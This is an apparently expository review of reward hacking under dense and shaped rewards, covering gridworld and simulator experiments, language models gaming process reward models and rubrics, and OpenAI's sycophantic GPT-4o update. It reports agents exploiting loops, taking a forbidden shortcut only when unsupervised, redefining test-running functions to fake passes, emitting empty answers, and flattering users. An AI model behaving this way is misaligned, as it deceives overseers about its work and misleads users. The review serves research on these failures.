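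To test this, the researchers raised the potential by 1, which turns the small bonus into a small penalty. Timed-out episodes then earned clearly less than successful ones, but 2 of 10 agents still never learned, so the per-step bonus can't be the whole explanation. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two others, which they didn't test. An agent with a narrow view may be unable to estimate values that depend on its position in the whole maze, or the automatic rescaling of rewards may distort the bonus. The experiment was also small. If the bonus had no effect on whether agents learn, a split as uneven as 3 failures against none would still occur in about a fifth of such experiments.

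### Nine hand-built proxies

In the mazes, the agent always received the true reward as well as the bonus. Designers more often replace the true reward entirely with a proxy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the best-known test of this case in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulators: road traffic, a pandemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and the treatment of a diabetes patient. For each proxy, they kept the simulator and the reward fixed, trained neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured both the proxy reward and the true reward.

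| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True value fell as networks grew | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
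| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival with little shooting in place of the score | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

Proxies with wrong weights led to hacking in one case out of four, while proxies that replaced or omitted a concept led to it in three out of four. This fits the theoretical result on omitted attributes, but four cases of each kind are too few to rely on.

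Larger networks tended to reach higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, small networks learned to merge onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly, while large networks blocked the on-ramp. In the pandemic simulation, large networks imposed restrictions earlier than small ones. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so it did well on everything the proxy measured. But the true reward also counted the political cost of imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them.

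The researchers also varied capability in ways other than size. When they let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, or gave the pandemic agent more test results, the true value fell while the proxy value stayed about the same. This isn't hacking in the strict sense of Skalse and colleagues, which requires the proxy value to rise while the true value falls.

When the proxy reward in Riverraid gave too little weight to smooth movement, more training first raised and then lowered the true value. The table lists no fall for this flaw because it records the effect of network size. The count of five out of nine therefore depends partly on which kind of capability the researchers varied.

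In four settings the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A sudden drop is perhaps unsurprising in the traffic example, because a car either merges or stays on the ramp. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no warning. The researchers therefore tried to detect bad policies without the true reward, by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Each of their three detectors worked well on some proxies but did little better than chance on at least one.

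Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes, both early in training and for the trained policy, and found hacking even where the correlation was strongly positive. Average speed in traffic was the only proxy they tested with a negative correlation, but Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for it when the simulated cars drove like people. Whether a proxy looks reasonable can thus depend on whose behaviour the designer uses to measure the correlation.

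Later studies, including Laidlaw and colleagues' tests of penalties, have reused these simulators and found the same failures. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used three runs per setting and describe the same blocked on-ramp and a pandemic policy that keeps strict restrictions when few people are infected. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses the traffic and pandemic simulators. These studies mainly vary the remedy, so they provide stronger evidence that the proxies are hackable than for the finding about network size.

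Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide some evidence on the effects of longer optimization. They corrected the proxy rewards using simulated human judgements, then continued training on the corrected rewards. Performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but eventually got worse in the diabetes simulation.

The diabetes setting also shows that what counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of true reward. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment, making cost the true reward and health risk the proxy. The larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, even after counting the savings from avoided hospital visits. In the later studies, health is the true reward and cost the proxy, and agents sacrifice the patient's health to save money. Both count as reward hacking, although the behavior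 that hacks one version is roughly what the other was meant to encourage.

Pan and colleagues show that plausible proxy rewards can fail under stronger optimization. But none of their nine proxies is a shaping bonus, and they had no sparse reward for comparison, so their results can't separate the effect of dense rewards from the effect of measuring the wrong thing.

### Teaching a humanoid robot to run

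Robot designers usually write shaping terms as direct rewards, which the agent collects at every step for being in a good state. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared this practice with potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. Every agent had the same base reward for following speed and turning commands, with penalties for things like jerky movement and high motor forces. Three shaping terms encouraged an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. At every step, the agent received each term's score in the direct version and the change in that score in the potential-based version.

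The researchers ran each version ten times, along with ten runs on the base reward alone, and compared how much base reward the agents earned. All three groups finished with similar rewards, though the potential-based agents learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher. The variance between their runs was also about half that of the other groups (0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping).

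The weight of a shaping term mattered more than the choice between direct and potential-based shaping did at the tuned weights. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one shaping term at a time from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With large direct weights, the agents gave up base reward to collect more shaping reward. The term for an upright torso hurt performance most, because a runner naturally leans and sways. The potential-based agents performed about equally well over most of the range. Direct shaping affected how the robots ran even at the tuned weights. Robots with direct shaping ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while those with potential-based shaping ran at 0.639 metres.

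Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the potential-based bonus because including it had made training unstable, so this was only an approximate test of the theorem, and the strict guarantee no longer applied. The omission adds a small direct reward to the bonus, at $1-\gamma$ of the weight, which is 1% here. At ten times its tuned weight, the direct term for an upright torso could contribute up to 50 points per step, five times the maximum for matching the commanded speed. The direct reward left in the potential-based version could contribute at most 0.1. The agents probably tolerated badly chosen weights largely because this distortion was so small.

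The base reward was also an imperfect proxy for the true reward. Agents trained on it alone ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. An exact potential-based bonus can't change which policy is best, so the better gait suggests that shaping helped the algorithm find a policy it otherwise missed, although the bonus's small deviation from the exact form may have contributed. The experiment covers only one simulated robot and one algorithm, PPO, and its direct terms caused stiff running at worst, rather than the endless loops seen in the mazes.

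### Language models in gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether language model agents exploit flawed rewards even though they have knowledge of mazes, goals and hazards before any training on the task. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017, into text that a model can read and answer with a move. Each world has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden score for the world's designers, and in some worlds the two deliberately differ.

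Boat Race is the closest match to a badly shaped reward. The agent is supposed to complete laps of a small track, and it earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn reward without completing laps by stepping onto one arrow, stepping back, and repeating.

Çağatan and Zhao first tested four large models without training them in these worlds. GPT-5-mini fell into the back-and-forth loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. They count results like GPT-5-mini's as reward hacking, but the prompts described neither the goal nor the reward, so the models weren't pursuing a reward they had been told about. Telling the non-reasoning version of the Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, which suggests that the unclear task was part of the problem.

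The training experiments are more informative. The researchers trained four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward alone. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of attempts (here, four) from the same starting point and reinforces those that score better than the rest. Every model scored very badly on both measures before training, so the gap that later appeared between them came from training.

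In Boat Race, models of all sizes learned the loop. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near zero. Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, because the models found the loop at once and never tried a full lap. Their own measurements suggest a simpler reason, which is that full laps earned little more observed reward than the loop. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps almost perfectly and earned 24, so a model that discovered laps would have gained only about two points by switching.

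Poor exploration is also a doubtful explanation for the results in Absent Supervisor. A short route to the goal crosses a tile that reduces the observed reward only when a supervisor is watching, while the hidden score penalizes the violation every time. The models learned to take the shortcut. More thorough exploration would find the longer, safe route, but that route earns less observed reward when nobody is watching, so a better optimizer would still choose the shortcut.

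This would also explain why the attempted fixes failed. In Absent Supervisor, crediting individual moves instead of whole episodes made no difference, and neither did showing the model ten past steps instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. A mild bonus for varied output had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times as strong made the models produce nonsense.

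Model size had a different effect here than in the study by Pan and colleagues. In Absent Supervisor, the hidden score rose from near zero in the smallest models to about 10 in two of three runs at 7 billion parameters, and to about 25 at 14 billion. The observed reward was still about 15 points higher than the hidden score at both sizes. Larger models therefore did better on both measures but still exploited the gap between them. The 14-billion-parameter runs in Boat Race and Absent Supervisor stopped before training had fully converged, so longer training might have changed their results.

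In Island Navigation, the observed reward and the hidden score are the same. The agent loses a point per step and has to reach a goal without stepping into water. Most of the trained models learned to walk into the water, because a short episode loses fewer points than a long one spent wandering, and an agent that hasn't yet found the goal has only those two outcomes to learn from. One run at 14 billion parameters learned to reach the goal, with a nearly perfect score. As with the early deaths in lava, a frequent signal led the agents to a bad policy that isn't optimal even under the reward they received.

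### What controlled experiments can establish

Because Khabibullaev and Dandekar held everything else fixed, they could attribute the failure of the progress-only bonus to its one-sided form. The cause of a failure in a large project is rarely this clear, because many parts of the system change together.

These experiments don't measure how often designers' rewards fail in general. Pan and colleagues built their nine proxies to be flawed, so their result of five cases out of nine applies only to those proxies. The gridworlds' creators also deliberately put a gap between the reward and the goal.

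Even within these worlds, the rates are uncertain. Three failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 7% to 65%. Researchers also tested most settings with only one learning algorithm. Pan and colleagues used PPO for traffic and the pandemic but other algorithms for Riverraid and diabetes, so some of the differences between their simulators may come from the algorithm rather than the proxy. To estimate how common reward hacking is, researchers would need to collect a representative sample of rewards that designers wrote for their own purposes and independently check what each agent learned.

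## Experiments on language models rewarded step by step

In the gridworlds, fixed rules computed every reward. No simple rule can grade each line of a mathematical argument, so dense feedback on a language model's reasoning usually comes from a second model trained to score each step. The language model being trained can then exploit the second model's mistakes as well as the way its scores are combined.

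### How step scores enter training

A process reward model reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. To build one, developers have to split solutions into steps, for example at every blank line, and collect labels for many of them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish two kinds of label. A correctness label records whether the step itself is right. A value label estimates how likely a solution continued from that step is to reach the right answer. Developers can estimate this value by having a model finish the solution many times. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the label is 0.25. A true but useless step, such as restating the problem, is labeled correct but leaves the value unchanged.

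A verifiable reward gives the policy one number after the last token, whereas a process reward model gives it a score $r_k$ at the end of each step $k$. With a process reward model, the return is normally the sum of these scores.

In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe step-by-step rewards as intermediate in density between a single reward at the end and a reward for every token. Step-by-step rewards are appealing because an answer with six good steps and a mistake in the seventh can earn credit for the six.

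But the sum also grows with every step that gets a positive score, even if the solution doesn't need it. Unlike a potential-based bonus, a step's score isn't offset by a later deduction, so a model can collect reward by padding its answer, much as the robot did by pacing.

### DeepSeek's verdict and what has changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, its report on a reasoning model trained mainly with verifiable rewards. The report listed process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. A learned reward model also leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates training. DeepSeek still found these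 models useful for ranking finished answers, but thought their benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the extra computation.

Liu and colleagues describe methods that partly solve the first two problems. One places step boundaries according to the model's confidence. Another finds the first error in a solution by binary search, so a 16-step solution needs about four checks instead of 16. But their overall judgement is close to DeepSeek's. They conclude that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at choosing among candidate answers, but that in reinforcement learning their advantage is "less clear" and they can be severely hacked.

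The main progress has been on the third problem. Starting from DeepSeek's verdict, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) asked in *Stop Summation* why a model that ranks answers well should fail as a reward. They explain that people usually rank finished answers by their lowest step score, whereas the training algorithm adds the step scores up.

### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

Take three invented answers to the same problem. Thinking steps here are steps that describe a plan without carrying it out.

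| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three thinking steps, one good step, one wrong step | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, −0.5 | 2.8 | −0.5 |
| Correct solution in three steps | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Three thinking steps and nothing else | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The process reward model correctly gave the faulty step in the wrong answer a negative score. Summing the step scores still ranks that answer above the correct one, because the positive scores on its thinking steps outweigh the negative score. Taking the minimum step score instead ranks the correct answer higher.

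The effect on learning is worse than the totals suggest. A training algorithm typically scores each step by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. In the wrong answer, these sums are 2.8, 1.9, 1.0, 0.1 and −0.5. If zero is the dividing line, training makes the thinking steps more likely and the wrong step less likely, so the model learns to plan and then avoid calculating. If the minimum is used instead of the sum, every step receives −0.5, and the whole answer becomes less likely.

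Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a nine-step answer from training. The sum of rewards from each step onwards was positive for the three thinking steps (2.54, 1.57 and 0.82) and negative for all six solution steps, including one that had scored 0.90 on its own. With their alternative, all nine values were slightly negative, and the largest reduction was at the first incorrect step.

They implement the minimum by reweighting the scores before the algorithm adds them up:

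$$r_k^* = \frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_k.$$

Steps with lower scores get more weight, and the temperature $T$ controls how much more. At $T = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, practically all the weight in the wrong answer goes to the step that scored −0.5. The reweighted scores add up to about −0.5 for that answer and 0.8 for the correct one. The total can never exceed the highest single score, so a model can no longer keep raising it by padding an answer.

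Taking the minimum removes the reward for adding more steps, but it doesn't require the model to answer the question. In the third row of the table, an answer that consists only of thinking steps has no weak step, so it scores 0.9 and beats the correct solution.

### The PURE experiments

Cheng and colleagues call their method PURE. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. They used it to train three language models on about 8,000 competition problems, sampling eight answers to each. They compared training with process rewards alone, with answer checks alone, and with process rewards on every problem plus answer checks on a random tenth of them.

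With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average over five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. This happened even when the researchers included the answer checks, so a small amount of accurate reward wasn't enough to offset a badly combined dense reward.

With the minimum, training on process rewards alone remained stable for much longer. Hacking began at step 270, when the share of correct answers fell sharply while process rewards kept rising. The researchers saw hacking in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept training about as stable as using answer checks throughout.

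The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. All runs with process rewards used the minimum.

| Language model | Untrained | Process rewards only | Answer checks only | Process rewards and a tenth of the answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combination scored highest for all three models, but the headline gain in average score, from 48.3 to 53.3, is fragile. On AMC23, a benchmark of 40 questions, accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. Those nine extra correct answers account for 4.5 of the 5 points. On Qwen2.5-7B the gain is smaller but more convincing, because accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on four of the five benchmarks. The scores also come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so a developer using process rewards alone would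 need some answer checks to know when to stop training.

Faster training is a stronger argument for dense rewards. On the MATH-500 benchmark, runs with process rewards needed about 30% as many training steps as runs with answer checks alone to reach the same accuracy. This count leaves out the work of labelling reasoning steps and the compute used to train the process reward model and run it on every answer.

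### Three ways the models hacked the scores

In the first kind of hacking that Cheng and colleagues describe, the model writes a plan but doesn't solve the problem. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, one model wrote seven titled steps on which identities to apply and never put in a number. Summing the step rewards encourages this because it turns a small difference between the scores for thinking steps and solving steps into a large one.

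The second kind is an answer written as one very long step. It was caused by the baseline, the typical reward that the algorithm subtracts to decide whether an answer did better than usual, rather than by the process reward model. In one version, the researchers subtracted the group's average reward per step at every step. Suppose that average is 0.2 and every answer has a total reward of 0.8. After the subtraction, a one-step answer gets 0.6, a four-step answer gets 0, and an eight-step answer gets −0.8. The model therefore learned to leave out the blank lines that separated steps, so the process reward model could no longer check its work step by step. In their example, the model misplaces a triangle and gets $\sqrt{545}$ for a length that should be 30, all in a single step. Subtracting a baseline at each token instead, with the same divisor for long and short answers, removed this incentive.

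The third kind is an answer with no content, such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This was the most common outcome of training on process rewards alone, and it occurred at step 270. The process reward model scores each step using only the problem and the text so far. A polite opening contains no mistake, and the reward model cannot detect that nothing follows it. Cheng and colleagues consider this failure unavoidable with process reward models of this design, but an answer check catches it immediately.

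Answer checks have weaknesses too. When the researchers doubled the process rewards in a combined run on Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, the language model had begun to produce long, highly repetitive answers that the answer check, the sparse part of the reward, accepted as correct. The process reward model, whose training data contained nothing like these answers, also failed to catch them. Giving such answers zero reward hardly helped, because the language model switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

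### Process reward models other than PURE's

Process reward models can be gamed even when developers don't sum the step scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested openly available models of this kind. For the Skywork models, which estimate the chance of success, the reward was the score of the last step. For a Qwen model, which looks for the first error, the reward was the lowest step score.

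The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with these scores as the only reward. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. With the Skywork reward models, the trained policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. With the Qwen reward model, it avoided errors by writing very little, much like the empty answers in PURE. The researchers attribute about 43% of the rise in reward to style.

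The low accuracy is weaker evidence against process rewards than it seems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can probably solve very few AIME problems, so it might have learned almost nothing from answer checks alone either. The experiment shows that the reward can climb to near its maximum without any real progress, but not that process rewards made a capable model worse.

Tiwari and colleagues also tested the scoring models directly. Rewording a solution or making it longer changed the score by less than 0.1 in nearly all cases, so these models were mostly free of the bias toward length found in older reward models. But when the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated problem, the Qwen model's score barely fell. This may partly explain why a policy could get high scores from it with text that had little to do with the question. The larger Skywork model's score usually dropped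 by about 0.8 when the solution and problem didn't match.

In another test, they searched for strings of tokens that would raise the score of a faulty solution. A string of 100 tokens raised the smallest Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it also worked on new problems. The same search failed against the Qwen model, whose score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Yet the policy trained on the Qwen model's scores still learned to hack it, so resisting one kind of attack is weak evidence that a reward will resist hacking during training.

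### When partial credit is accurate

A process reward model can fail because its scores are wrong, because of how they are combined, or because partial progress is the wrong thing to reward. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, nearly eliminated wrong scores by working on a single AIME question, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. They identified five parts of the correct solution in advance and had a language model check for each. Later parts earned exponentially more credit.

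Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training on the final answer alone raised this to 10.2%, and training with partial credit raised it to 92.2%. The successful solutions also combined steps differently from the reference solution. This is probably the clearest demonstration of why developers want dense rewards, although the researchers didn't measure hacking. The setup is also idealized, because they trained and tested on the same question, and nobody can write out the milestones by hand for thousands of problems.

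One of their runs shows how partial credit can mislead a developer. They first trained a copy of the model to avoid the correct answer, so that it never solved the problem. When they then trained it with partial credit, its reward climbed to about 0.6, but it still solved the problem in 0% of attempts. The reward measured real progress, because the model had relearned some intermediate steps, but a developer who watched only the reward would have expected at least some correct answers.

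In a simpler task, Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation and gave partial credit for similar text. Qwen3-1.7B initially produced the quotation about 0.5% of the time. It reached 10% when rewarded only for exact matches and nearly 50% with partial credit. But a copy that already produced the quotation 14% of the time did better when rewarded only for exact matches. The researchers suspect that partial credit made close approximations too rewarding.

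### Credit for each test passed

Some developers expect dense rewards to reduce hacking because they think a model has less room to cheat when the reward covers more of its work. Yang and colleagues consider dense rewards easier to hack, but even they accept that feedback on intermediate steps can keep the reasoning in line with the final goal.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, examined the question using a dense reward that only grades the outcome more finely. Their model, Qwen3-4B, wrote programs for medium and hard coding problems. In the sparse version, it earned the full correctness reward if its program passed every test and no correctness reward otherwise. In the dense version, it earned a share of the reward for each test passed. Both versions had the same loophole, since the model could redefine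 the function that runs the tests and so appear to pass them all.

The dense reward made little difference. Hacking took over slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant, and its final level was almost the same. The models trained with partial credit wrote slightly better programs.

The models discovered the loophole at about the same time but took a little longer to adopt it. Wong and colleagues attribute this small delay to how the algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 hacks the tests and earns 3 points. If the other 15 all earn zero, the hack scores about 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average. If instead five earn zero, five earn 1 point and five earn 2, it scores only about 2.0 standard deviations above. GRPO therefore reinforces the first hacks less strongly when other attempts earn partial rewards,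 but the hacks still have an advantage because they earn the highest possible reward.

This result differs from PURE's because credit per test uses the same measurement as the all-or-nothing reward. It therefore adds no new judge to fool and no way to earn more than the full reward, but it also can't close a loophole in that measurement. The comparison covers one small model and one loophole, and partial credit might do more where an honest solution is easier to reach.

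### Rewards for each item on a checklist

Many tasks have no tests or known answer to check a response against. For these, developers increasingly use a rubric, a checklist of things a good response should contain. A language model judges each item, and the reward is usually the weighted share of items satisfied. This reward arrives only at the end of the response, so it isn't dense in time. But it gives partial credit, as summed step scores do, so a response can make up for failing one item by gaining points on others.

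*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this on medical advice. It trains Qwen3-4B on rubrics, then measures coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by doctors and not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. Two judges who saw the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model in about 66% and 94% of comparisons.

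The researchers could see the incentive to game the reward before training began, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by mentioning a few medical terms, even if it left out the most important recommendation.

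To measure how much of the damage came from summing the items, they kept the wording of every criterion but grouped related ones, giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met. Suppose a correct triage decision and a reminder to drink water carry equal weight, and the model gets the decision right 10% of the time. With a sum, always including the reminder adds its full weight to the score. If the two are grouped, including the reminder adds twice that weight but only when the decision is also right, so on average it adds a fifth as much. Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length was a symptom rather than the cause.

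When the groups were rewritten and also lost their credit for specific failures, such as delaying urgent care, appropriateness reached 36.8 and coverage 35.0. Both scores were higher than with the summed rubric, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's.

Much of the loss therefore remains unexplained, and the rubrics themselves may be a cause. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a medical model that strong judges preferred to its untrained version on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric. Without the rubric, judges of the same kind preferred the untrained version on 78.4%. Because the judges were strong, the rubric's contents are a more likely cause than judging errors. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds that 90.2% of the weight in those rubrics rewarded the presence of some piece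 of content. Such a rubric rarely rewards the model for leaving anything out. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

These studies rely on language models to judge which answers are better, even where doctors wrote the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's verdicts with those of a stronger judge from another model family, but notes that the stronger judge isn't ground truth either. The size of the damage is therefore less certain than its direction. Rubrics also don't always cause damage. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same two judges preferred the trained model for creative writing and dialogue, and they disagreed about science.

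### Rewards for each turn

An agent that browses the web or uses tools may act for dozens of turns before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that when the only reward comes at the end, longer interactions make it harder to work out which turns mattered. *PAIR* (2026) lists several methods researchers have proposed for rewarding individual turns, including comparisons between branches that start from the same point, verdicts from a second language model, and separately trained reward models. It proposes computing a score from the agent's internal activity instead.

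These sources of reward differ in what an agent could exploit. Comparing branches by their final results depends on the same outcome check as a sparse reward, so it resembles giving credit for each test. A second model's verdict on each turn has the weaknesses of a process reward model. Both claims rest on analogy, because researchers have mostly evaluated such agents by whether they complete the task. To test the claims, researchers would have to train the same agent with and without rewards for each turn and count exploits as well as successes.

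According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained to maximize the score of its next reply tends to do so at the expense of the conversation as a whole. The researchers therefore trained a model over whole conversations with a simulated user. The reward model's scores kept rising, but performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, improved at first and then declined, as it had when they trained on single replies. The model also learned some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once and offering the user a list of options.

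## Observed cases and studies of reward designers

In most of the experiments, researchers deliberately looked for reward hacking. The best-known cases came from people who were trying to get an agent to do a task and saw from its behavior that they had rewarded something else. Researchers have since studied reward designers too, by checking their published rewards and observing them as they write new ones.

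### Four classic cases

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm published a study in which an agent was meant to learn to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it a bonus for moving towards the goal. According to Forbes and colleagues, the agent learned to ride in small circles, which let it collect the bonus forever without arriving. Forbes and colleagues call the resulting reward infinite, which is true only if future rewards are not discounted.

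Ng and colleagues described a second case in 1999. A soccer-playing robot received a bonus for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, which produces far more touches than playing does. The bonus probably looked like a fair measure of good play because a player who controls the ball touches it often.

In both cases the designers had added a shaping bonus that the agent could earn repeatedly. The third famous case, a boat that went in circles, looks similar but involved a different kind of reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect racing ability and had included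 the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players. According to OpenAI, that score was also higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally. So a better learning algorithm would not have fixed the problem.

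Later accounts of CoastRunners differ slightly from OpenAI's. Krakovna and colleagues call the points for targets a shaping reward, but in OpenAI's account they were the game's own score. Forbes and colleagues write that the agent repeatedly crashed into obstacles to short-circuit the track, but OpenAI described the crashes as incidental. Whether the points were a shaping reward affects the remedy. The designers of the bicycle task could have removed their bonus and kept the original reward for reaching the goal, whereas removing the points for targets in CoastRunners would have left the agent with little to learn from.

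The fourth case is the flipped Lego brick. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The agents made no progress when rewarded only for a finished stack, so the researchers added partial credit. In the final version, the agent received 0.125 for getting its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for stacking it. It also received credit that rose smoothly as the hand approached the brick and as the brick approached its place.

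While Popov and colleagues were working out their reward terms, one agent flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. They explain that they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. In the original account, the error was in the partial credit for an intermediate step, although Krakovna and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to describe a final outcome.

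Popov and colleagues mention two other failures. One agent learned a grip that was no use for stacking. Another held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. This was probably not the best policy. The final returns of over 100 in episodes of 150 steps suggest that the agent collected its reward at every step. With the final reward values, holding the brick exactly above its place for the whole episode would earn at most 75, since an unstacked brick earns at most 0.5 per step. Stacking it by step 50 would earn 100 from the remaining steps alone. But until an agent has completed a stack, letting go has only ever lowered its reward.

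Dense rewards worked overall in the study. After the corrections, the trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions.

### Released language models

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

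OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, and it also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The user ratings, which people often cite as the cause, probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers.

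Adding a useful signal can make the combined reward favor flattery even if the old signal is as accurate as before. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users rate the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.08. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.04. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account gives no weights.

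OpenAI missed the problem partly because of how it tested the update. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model also seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, one of the things it had trained the model to maximize. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

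From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose the model's personality. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

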